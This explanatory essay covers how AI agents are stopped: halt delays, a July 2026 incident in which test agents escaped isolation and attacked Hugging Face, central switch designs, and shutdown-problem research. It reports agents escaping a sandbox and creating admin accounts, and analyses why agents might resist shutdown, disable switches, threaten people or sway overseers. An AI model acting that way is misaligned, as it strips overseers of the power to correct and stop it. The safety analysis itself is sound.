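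Halting one process may not stop an AI agent, because companies often run several copies of it, and many use supervising software that restarts any program that crashes. An engineer who kills the billing agent may find it running again a few seconds later unless she has also set that software to leave it off. ISO's manual-reset rule prevents this kind of restart on a factory floor.

The operator also has to revoke the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems. They remain valid after the process has ended, so a surviving copy of the agent or a thief could use them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends credentials that expire quickly and give each program only the access it needs. A key that expires after ten minutes stops working even if nobody cancels it. If the operator withdraws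 access too early, though, the agent may close an old account and then be unable to open the new one. The operator can also cut off the agent's computing power, which works even if its software ignores commands but may shut down other programs on the same machines.

The agent may have started tasks that keep running after it is stopped. If it has scheduled a faulty billing run for tonight on another server, customers will get wrong bills even if staff stop the agent this afternoon. Staff need a list of what it started, preferably from a log that the agent doesn't write. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff had to shut down six groups of programs and remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

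Finally, staff have to repair whatever is half done by refunding the overcharged customers, reopening missing accounts and correcting the emails. This may take weeks, and some harm can't be undone, such as when an overcharge makes someone miss a rent payment. Staff also have to find the cause before they restart the agent, or they will have to stop it again.

### Which delay to shorten

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is its speed multiplied by the total delay. Suppose staff need 90 seconds to notice a fault and 60 to decide on a stop, and the command needs 30 to take effect. An agent that performs two actions a second will then perform

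$$2 \times (90 + 60 + 30) = 360$$

actions, and ten such agents will perform 3,600. These numbers are only an illustration, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

| Improvement | Total delay | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 s | 360 |
| Halve the time the command takes | 165 s | 330 |
| Halve the time to decide | 150 s | 300 |
| Halve the time to notice | 135 s | 270 |
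| Pause automatically on an alert, then decide | 120 s | 240 |

Each second saved prevents two actions, whichever step it comes from, so shortening the longest step, which here is noticing the problem, usually prevents the most. A switch that took effect instantly would remove only the last 30 seconds and still leave 300 actions. Pausing the agent before deciding whether to stop it removes a whole minute, but every false alarm then interrupts its work. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that can wait, but not for software that controls a patient's breathing.

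An operator can also slow the agent down. At one action every ten seconds, the original three minutes allow only 18 actions. But one action may do more harm than the other 359. If the tenth action deletes the only copy of a database, then at the original speed it happens five seconds after the fault begins, and none of the improvements in the table would prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. If nobody can undo an action, a person has to approve it beforehand, or the agent must not have permission to take it.

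The agents in the July intrusion were slower than the one in the example. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That averages one every 22 seconds, or about eight in three minutes. The total was large because the agents ran for four and a half days.

### How long it took in July 2026

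OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment it meant to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the test problems. Most of the following dates come from a technical report OpenAI published in August, and the time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline. Times are in UTC.

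| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the affected internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents have internet access again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
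| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the intrusion, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives the next alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and links its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the research model's family is shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
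| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

Eleven and a half days passed between the agents regaining internet access and OpenAI's next alert. Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert, so about 98% of the time before the first stop was spent without anyone noticing the problem. Stopping the runs faster after the alert would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself almost six days before the alert. But five and a half hours is still long for a software agent, which could take about 40,000 actions in that time at the worked example's rate of two per second.

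The earlier dates suggest that detection wasn't the only problem. Staff noticed something on 27 June but decided that no stop was necessary. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The timing may explain some of the delay, although OpenAI's report doesn't give it as a reason.

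The stop of 5 July failed in a different way. Staff took a service offline, revoked credentials, fixed the problems they had found and resumed the tests two days later. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. Requiring a manual reset prevents accidental restarts, but staff can still restart a system deliberately before they have fully diagnosed the problem.

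The later stops took days even on OpenAI's own computers. Ten days passed between the alert of 19 July and the shutdown of the last version that staff had missed. Stopping running agents accounted for only some of that delay, since the company was also retiring a family of models and rebuilding compromised systems. But an operator needs a complete list of what is running and where to be sure it has stopped everything.

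On 27 June the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI has since reversed that default. Software now monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts summon staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a mechanism to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

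This reform is sensible, but the two half-hours together would still allow 7,200 actions in the worked example, and they are targets rather than measured times. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but this is the company's own estimate, and its engineers improved their detection methods with the benefit of hindsight. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

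### Where the system runs

Whether anyone can stop a system also depends on who controls the computers and accounts it uses.

| Where the system runs or acts | Who can stop it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| On its operator's own servers | The operator | Forgotten copies and scheduled tasks |
| Through other people's systems | The operator can halt the agent; each owner must secure their own system | Copies, accounts and changes elsewhere |
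| As a public model on anyone's computer | Whoever runs each copy | Every other copy |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks a cutoff switch is probably trivial to build when a company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall. He thinks local action like this could have been enough for the incidents so far, but calls a global shutdown almost impossible. The July record supports his view of the engineering, since OpenAI could stop its own test runs once it found out that it needed to.

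When an AI agent acts through other people's systems, the knowledge and power needed to stop it are split among several organisations. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. It could cut its own network and revoke its own credentials, but it couldn't halt the agents at their source. OpenAI could, but it didn't yet know that the agents were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the agents to OpenAI on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials.

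Stopping an AI system is harder if it spreads software that copies itself. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot imagines an AI system spreading a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to stop the copy on each device, all at the same time, because any copy they missed could start the spread again.

A developer gives up the power to stop a model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. If the developer later discovers a fault, it can withdraw the download and publish a warning, but it can't switch off the copies people already have.

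Hugging Face's investigation of an attack shows why people may still want a model that no provider can stop. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own servers. No provider could interrupt their work, and an attacker using the model would have the same advantage.

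### Dependence and the central switch

Shutting down an AI system harms the people who depend on it, even if the switch is reliable. Papernot warns that as institutions build AI into their work, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate services. A hospital that uses one model to transcribe notes, schedule operations and answer the phone would lose all three services at once.

This affects the decision to stop as well as its consequences. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability $p$, a stop would then prevent harm worth $H$, and the stop itself costs $C$. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

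$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be £1 million and a stop costs £10,000, staff should stop the system when they think there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is genuine. If the organisation has come to depend on the system and a stop costs £300,000, that threshold rises to 30%. Staff will probably spend longer gathering evidence, and the system will keep working while they do. Vermeer also doubts that companies have the right incentives, because the company that shuts down a system bears the competitive and operational costs. It may not bear much of the harm to others, so its threshold may be too high.

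Organisations can make a shutdown less disruptive by planning for it, as McEachran (2026) advises in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The hospital could keep a paper schedule, train staff to answer the phones and practise working without the model. Developers can also make it possible to stop part of a system. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, so that staff needn't choose between shutting down everything and doing nothing. This approach fits Kahana's description of a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" better than the image of one big lever, which Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls reductive.

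Some people still want a central switch, and several bills in the US Congress would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. Nitzberg suggests building a switch into data-centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The advantage over a stop command is that a broken connection would halt the system instead of leaving it out of control. The switch could also stop public models, as long as they ran on such chips.

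But the signal would have to be extremely reliable. At one message a minute, a chip needs 525,600 messages a year. If each had a 99.999% chance of arriving, independently of the others, the chip would still stop by mistake about five times a year. Designers could make it wait for three missed messages in a row, but that would delay every real stop by two minutes, or 240 actions at the speed in the worked example. It also wouldn't help much with a damaged cable, which would block many messages in a row.

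A central switch would also be a target. Someone who took control of it could shut down hospitals and banks along with the AI systems they use, or threaten to, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. Someone who could forge the signal could keep a dangerous system running. Requiring several authorities to agree on a shutdown would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the decision. Separate switches controlled by individual operators limit the damage from a mistake or an attack, but each works only if its operator is willing to use it.

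## Whether an AI system will let itself be stopped

An escalator's stop button works partly because the escalator can't interfere with it, but an AI agent with access to its operator's computers might change the settings that let staff stop it, or persuade them not to. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. That plan fails if the machines have both a reason and the means to prevent it.

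An agent is "shutdownable" if it shuts down when told to and does not act to prevent the command. Shutdownability is one part of corrigibility, the wider disposition to tolerate or assist correction. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, requires more than accepting shutdown, and Thorstad (2026) lists its requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should preserve their ability to correct it as it changes. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a stop button that a merely shutdownable agent might leave broken.

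### The basic argument

"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote. He is one of the researchers behind the best-known model of the problem, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built to examine that remark. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to achieve the most of it.
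2. It will achieve less of the goal if someone switches it off before it has finished.
3. It can predict that someone may switch it off, and it can make this less likely.
4. Making it less likely costs less of the goal than it saves.

The agent will therefore interfere with the switch. Suppose the billing agent has 400 customers left to move and estimates a 50% chance that staff will switch it off now, so it expects to lose 200 customers' worth of work. If it could disable the switch in the time it takes to move five customers, its expected net gain would be 195 customers' worth of work. The argument holds even if the agent doesn't fear death or dislike the staff, and even if its goal is completely harmless.

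Each premise can fail. The first treats the agent as a consistent optimiser, but a language model's behaviour depends on its training as well as on the goal in its instructions. The second is false for some goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) excludes goals that an agent can achieve by delegating the work or by starting a process that then runs without it. Thorstad points out that an agent may also have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Resisting shutdown might then help with the invoices but defeat a more important goal.

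The third premise becomes more plausible as companies give agents web browsers and the ability to run code. Whether the fourth holds depends on the case, and even when it does, the argument doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Clark acknowledges an analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who concludes that if an agent's desires are picked at random, people shouldn't assume it is more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival. So the argument identifies a reason that many agents would have, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular agent will do.

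### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to make the second premise false. The robot in their game aims at whatever is good for a particular human, without knowing exactly what that is. If she switches it off, she gives it evidence about its goal.

The robot has an action in mind, whose value to the human is $U$. She knows $U$, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means telling her the plan and leaving the switch in her hands. If she is rational, she lets the robot proceed when $U$ is positive and switches it off when $U$ is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so

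$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It estimates an 80% chance that she would like the hotel, an outcome worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that she would hate it, an outcome worth −20.

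| Option | She would like it (80%) | She would hate it (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking is worth 4 more than booking, because the owner prevents a loss of 20 in one case out of five.

This only works because her decision depends on $U$. A power cut that stops the assistant half the time would do so whether or not the hotel is a good idea. Waiting for it would be worth half of 4, so the assistant would have a reason to install a battery, even though it has no reason to disable its owner's switch.

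### When deferring stops paying

People make mistakes when they review a machine's proposals. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the hotel is good or bad. Asking is then worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20 \times e \;=\; 8 - 12e$$

This falls to 4, the value of booking at once, when $e = 1/3$. If she is wrong more often than that, not asking gives a better result by her own standards.

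The allowance of one error in three is generous, but it depends on how unsure the assistant is. If the assistant were 99% sure that she would like the hotel, booking would be worth 9.7 and asking $9.9 - 10.1e$, so asking would lose its advantage at an error rate of about 2%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example with a threshold of about 1.2%, and shows that at any error rate above zero, a confident enough assistant will stop deferring. Besides being careless, the owner might lie about what she wants or deceive herself, or the assistant might mishear her.

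Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, they say, shouldn't show him a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

$\Delta$ is the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative. $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot act when the action has value $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on how good the action is. The second term is the value that would be lost through her interventions if they were random.

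The assistant's confidence may also be misplaced. Suppose it is 99% sure about the hotel when the real chance is 50%, and its owner makes a mistake 5% of the time. By its own estimate, asking is worth about 9.4 and booking 9.7, so it books without asking. At the real odds, booking is worth −5 and asking 4.25. Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the game. The game was attractive because designers didn't have to write down human preferences correctly, since the robot would let people correct it. But designers now have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

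Even an assistant that starts with suitable doubts may lose them by watching its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Suppose the assistant, still 80% sure, can read its owner's old travel diary, which predicts her taste with a 2% error rate, while she herself errs 10% of the time. Following the diary is worth 7.76 and asking her is worth 6.8, so the assistant has a reason to disable the switch, read the diary and decide alone. She gains from this too if the diary is reliable, but if she wrote it before she had children, her tastes may have changed, and the assistant has excluded from the decision the one person who could have told it that.

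Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot that is too uncertain will readily defer but will be too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of efficiency is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for agents that operate a whole computer. But in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

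An AI system may not defer even to a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI system that have different information, and proves that the system may have an incentive to disable its off switch. Suppose the assistant knows that the owner's employer will pay for the hotel, but she sees only the price and the assistant can't tell her. She would sensibly refuse, and an assistant acting in her interest would have a reason to book it anyway. Better communication would fix this case, but communicating is harder when the relevant fact is somewhere in a million lines of code.

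Neth also questions whether AI agents would value the information at all. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead them. Agents that aren't sure they will update their beliefs correctly may do the same, and exact updating is often computationally infeasible. This objection is more speculative than the one about human error, because nobody knows whether future agents will follow any of these decision rules.

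The game refutes the claim that every competent agent has a reason to resist being stopped. But the agent's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident, and people most need to stop an agent that is confident and mistaken.

### Making the agent indifferent

Soares and colleagues tried to keep the agent's original goal and remove its interest in the button. Their starting point was utility indifference, a method that compensates the agent for a shutdown with exactly what it would otherwise lose. Let $U_N$ be its score for normal work and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly. The agent then maximises

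$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + c & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$c = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}]$$

If the billing agent's expected score is 400 for carrying on and 1 for shutting down, $c$ is 399. Adding $c$ to the shutdown score makes both scores 400, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or by pressing it.

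An agent with utility indifference also loses nothing if the button stops working. Suppose the program that listens for the stop command uses a little memory, and deleting it would let the agent move one more customer. The agent would then have a small reason to delete the program and no reason to keep it. It also wouldn't spend effort repairing the button, so utility indifference doesn't make it corrigible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the 2015 approach can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, while a robot in their own game gains from leaving the switch working.

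Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addresses what an agent learns from being interrupted. If people stop a robot many times during training, it might learn to avoid the places where they stop it. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms. Both learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

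$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the weight given to later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whatever the robot did there. Sarsa uses the action $a'$ that the robot took, even if a person forced it to.

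Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for unloading a lorry and 7 for stacking shelves indoors, and $\gamma$ is 1. On half of its trips to the loading bay, staff stop it at the door and make it wait, for which it gets no reward. Q-learning gives going to the door a value of 10, because it uses the value of the best action there, which is unloading. Sarsa gives it a value of 5, because it averages the trips on which the robot unloaded with those on which it had to wait. The Sarsa robot therefore stays indoors, having been unintentionally trained to avoid the door where staff can stop it.

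A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When a person interrupts the robot, the modified Sarsa computes its target using the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, so the door is again worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong also limit how often people interrupt the robot, so that it can still learn what unloading is worth.

The result covers temporary interruptions, after which the robot goes back to learning. If the training software recorded a permanent shutdown as an ordinary end to the task, with no further reward, a robot trained with Q-learning would learn to avoid the shutdown too. An agent that can read about its off switch may also work out what the switch does without experiencing it, and no adjustment to these targets would prevent that.

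### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley's 2024 paper *The shutdown problem* seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley and Soares's group each proved theorems suggesting that few agents meet all three requirements.

An agent that cares only about making paperclips illustrates the idea behind the theorems. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, where a trajectory is everything the agent does until it shuts down. If the long trajectory gains one paperclip, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short one gains the paperclip instead, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. The agent lacks a reason to resist or seek shutdown only if it values the two trajectories exactly equally, which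 is rare.

The theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so any lack of preference is as fragile as this tie. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. People often lack a preference between two options even after one of them improves. Someone who chooses pistachio ice cream on some days and mint on others may keep doing so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley wants agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

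This might suggest that a POST-agent will toss a coin between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses a definite length. Each action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He then adds a condition that any sensible agent should meet, which is that it won't pay to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. A customer who likes every flavour on an ice cream wheel equally won't bribe the seller to rig it. It follows that a POST-agent won't pay to change the odds of an early or late shutdown. Thornley calls this neutrality and works through a case with the paperclip agent:

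| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Whether shutdown comes early or late, allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, so the neutral agent allows it.

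This works whatever the agent's goal is, so people could switch off even an agent with the wrong goal, such as one that cares only about paperclips. Thornley therefore offers POST as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give the agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He thinks POST should be easier to instil than either, because it doesn't depend on complicated facts about what people want.

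The proof assumes that resisting shutdown has some drawback for the agent. It usually does, if only a little lost time. But suppose the computer that holds the switch is also powerful, and seizing it would let the agent make more paperclips whether shutdown came early or late. The agent would then prefer to seize the computer, by the same comparison. The staff would lose their switch even though the agent wasn't acting to survive.

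Some decision theorists think agents with incomplete preferences are exploitable, because a series of trades can make them pay for something they could have had for free. Such agents might then complete their preferences to protect themselves. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call sticking to the plan irrational, but engineers only need it to be possible.

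To train a POST-agent, developers give it less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, and keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to choose lengths at random. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents that collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. They score neutrality as

$$-\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

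where $p_l$ is the probability that the agent brings about length $l$. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent picks each half of the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Their other measure, usefulness, is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

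Thorstad objects that this measure leaves out what an agent loses by sometimes choosing the short game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. If it chooses each game half the time and plays both perfectly, its usefulness score is 100%, but it collects only 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

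A neutral agent outside the grid wouldn't choose lengths at random, since all its options would leave some chance of every length, but it still wouldn't give anything up to keep running. For example, a neutral delivery robot wouldn't take a longer route around a deep puddle if the only problem were that the puddle would stop it working. To change that, its designers would have to make it count a ruined robot as a loss in its own right. That seems manageable for puddles, but they would have to anticipate every case in which an agent should protect itself, and we can't learn from grid experiments how many there are.

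### Agents whose goal is to shut down

A few researchers propose building agents that prefer to be shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, compares such an agent to a boiler's safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. The agent's main goal is to be off, and its second goal is to do useful work. A weak agent can't reach its own off switch, so it does useful work instead. If the agent is more powerful than its makers expected, it can reach the switch and shuts itself down. Alternatively, the makers could promise to shut the agent down as a reward for good work.

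Conitzer would put two barriers around the agent, a deliberately weak inner one with the off switch behind it and an outer one that is as strong as possible. Any ability that would worry people should also be enough to get the agent through the inner barrier. For example, if people fear an agent with free access to the internet, they can set up a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. Other safety systems also watch for dangerous abilities, but here the agent has less reason to hide them, because they help it reach its goal.

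The agent might still shut itself down in a harmful way. In Conitzer's extreme example, it blows up the world. It might delay shutdown while it rearranges things to make sure the shutdown works, or create other AI systems to check that it stays off. It might fail to shut itself down for years, then succeed after people have come to depend on it. And when an agent does shut itself down, its owners might make the switch harder to reach and restart the agent.

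Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following his plan would never create a dangerous system. It assumes that before any system becomes dangerous, developers will test a weaker one that can already reach the switch, that the weaker system will press it immediately, and that the developers will then stop building stronger ones. He calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show what could go wrong. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because a company that has just paid for an expensive model would have to abandon the whole line of research because the model switched itself off.

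Conitzer's proof doesn't cover the danger that an agent that wants to be off will try to frighten people, because people shut down systems that frighten them. Suppose its owners have promised to switch it off after a month of good work, and it puts the chance that they will keep the promise at 90%. If a credible threat would get it switched off today, the threat is the better plan, and the agent might have to do some real harm to make it credible. The risk comes from agents that can alarm people but can't reach the switch, since an agent that can reach it has no need to threaten anyone. If the owners refuse to shut down agents that make threats, they lose the response they would want to a serious threat. They could instead switch the agent off whenever it asks, but then it would never do any work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) likewise describes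 an agent that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful.

Thornley avoids this problem by requiring that the agent not try to get the button pressed. Thorstad leaves that requirement out, because an agent should perhaps encourage people to shut it down if its actions are about to cause a catastrophe. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt go further with "shutdown instructability", which requires the agent to ensure that people order a shutdown whenever its continued operation would do more harm than good. These positions are compatible if designers can distinguish a warning from a threat. An agent warns people by telling them about a danger that exists anyway, and threatens them by creating a danger in order to be switched off.

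### How hard the problem is

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as most of this work suggests. He asks whether AI systems would refuse to stop even when carrying on would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The basic argument doesn't establish that they would, because such a catastrophe would make most goals harder to achieve, including many selfish ones. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, several of which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites. Thorstad replies that the most comprehensive study he examined involved no significant harm and that clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance.

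Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on the pavement, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may change its mind when someone urgently tells it to stop, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. The agent may also care about respecting the request. That would violate one of Thornley's conditions, which is that the agent be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button.

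A request to stop can be strong evidence that a plan is bad. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 and otherwise expects to gain 10, so the plan is worth about 9 on average. If people always object to disastrous plans and object to only 2% of good ones, an objection raises the chance of disaster to almost 5%. The plan is then worth about −38, and the agent should stop. But if the agent believes that people object to half of all good plans, an objection raises the chance to only 0.2%, the plan is still worth about 8, and the agent carries on. So unless the agent cares about obeying for its own sake, Thorstad's reply relies on the same assumption as the off-switch game, that the agent trusts people's judgement enough to learn from it.

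He is more convincing about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every reward function that makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation, they construct another by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. A patient agent with the second function avoids shutdown. The chance that the agent favours shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls with each additional state that allows such a swap.

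Thorstad objects that agents don't learn this way. Someone who has learned not to steal goats won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly. This objection undermines the assumption of equal chances, but it doesn't show that models have learned to accept shutdown. Thorstad agrees that developers may need to include more shutdown requests in training.

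His conclusion also doesn't cover ordinary stops, which are most of the stops that people need. A system that would stop to save humanity might still resist when staff want to stop it over some wrong invoices.

Clark presses the problem in a form that doesn't depend on catastrophe. He considers an agent whose goal is settled, by which he means that it sees no corrective value in being overruled. It doesn't expect people to teach it anything about its goal or to catch its mistakes. Write $X^*$ for how much of the goal it would achieve if nobody ever intervened, $v$ for how likely people are to intervene, and $d(v)$ for the loss it expects from this. Its expected achievement is

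$$X^* - d(v)$$

which falls as $v$ rises, as long as interventions do some harm to the goal. Clark admits that, with these conditions attached, the claim is nearly true by definition. The more interesting part is what he says about agents with good goals.

An agent that aims at human welfare can't achieve its goal by getting rid of humanity. But it could influence the few people able to overrule it so that they never do, and leave everyone else as well off as before. If its goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, the harm to those few barely lowers the total. Suppose 20 people oversee a system that serves ten million. On Clark's simplest assumptions, the harm to the overseers deters the agent only if their share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would gain by controlling them. The 20 overseers are 0.0002% of the population, so a gain of 0.001% would be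 enough to make controlling them worthwhile.

The sum comes out differently if the agent counts living under accountable government as part of people's welfare, because then everyone is worse off when it controls the overseers. It also comes out differently if the agent treats people's independence as something it must never violate. Clark accepts that an agent with little to lose from intervention has little reason to manage anyone, and he says it is contested how common settled goals are. His argument is therefore a warning about a particular design, but it does show that shutting down on command isn't enough, since an agent could obey every order to stop and still influence the people who decide whether to give one.

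Clark's exception suggests a remedy. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes isn't settled in his sense. It has a reason not to influence their judgement, because overseers it has taught to agree with it can no longer tell it when it is wrong.

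## Taking over manual control

Stopping an AI system leaves its task unfinished, even when the system complies. A hotel booking can wait until somebody has time to finish it, but a car at motorway speed needs a driver as soon as the automation stops, and that driver may have been reading a message a moment earlier.

### From alert to steady control

A takeover has six steps, each of which needs something from the person and something from the machine.

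| Step | What the person needs | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Senses free to notice a signal | Early detection of its own limits, and a signal that is hard to miss |
| Attention returns | To be awake and able to drop the other activity | A way to interrupt that activity, such as pausing a film |
| Understanding | Knowledge of the task and time to look around | A clear display of what it is doing and what has gone wrong |
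| Choosing an action | Practice with similar problems | Few competing alarms |
| Acting | Hands and feet in position | Controls that work and that override the automation |
| Stabilising | Manual skill | No further interference |

The steps can overlap. A driver may grab the wheel before she knows why the alarm is sounding, and may then steer into the next lane without checking that it is empty.

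### How long drivers take

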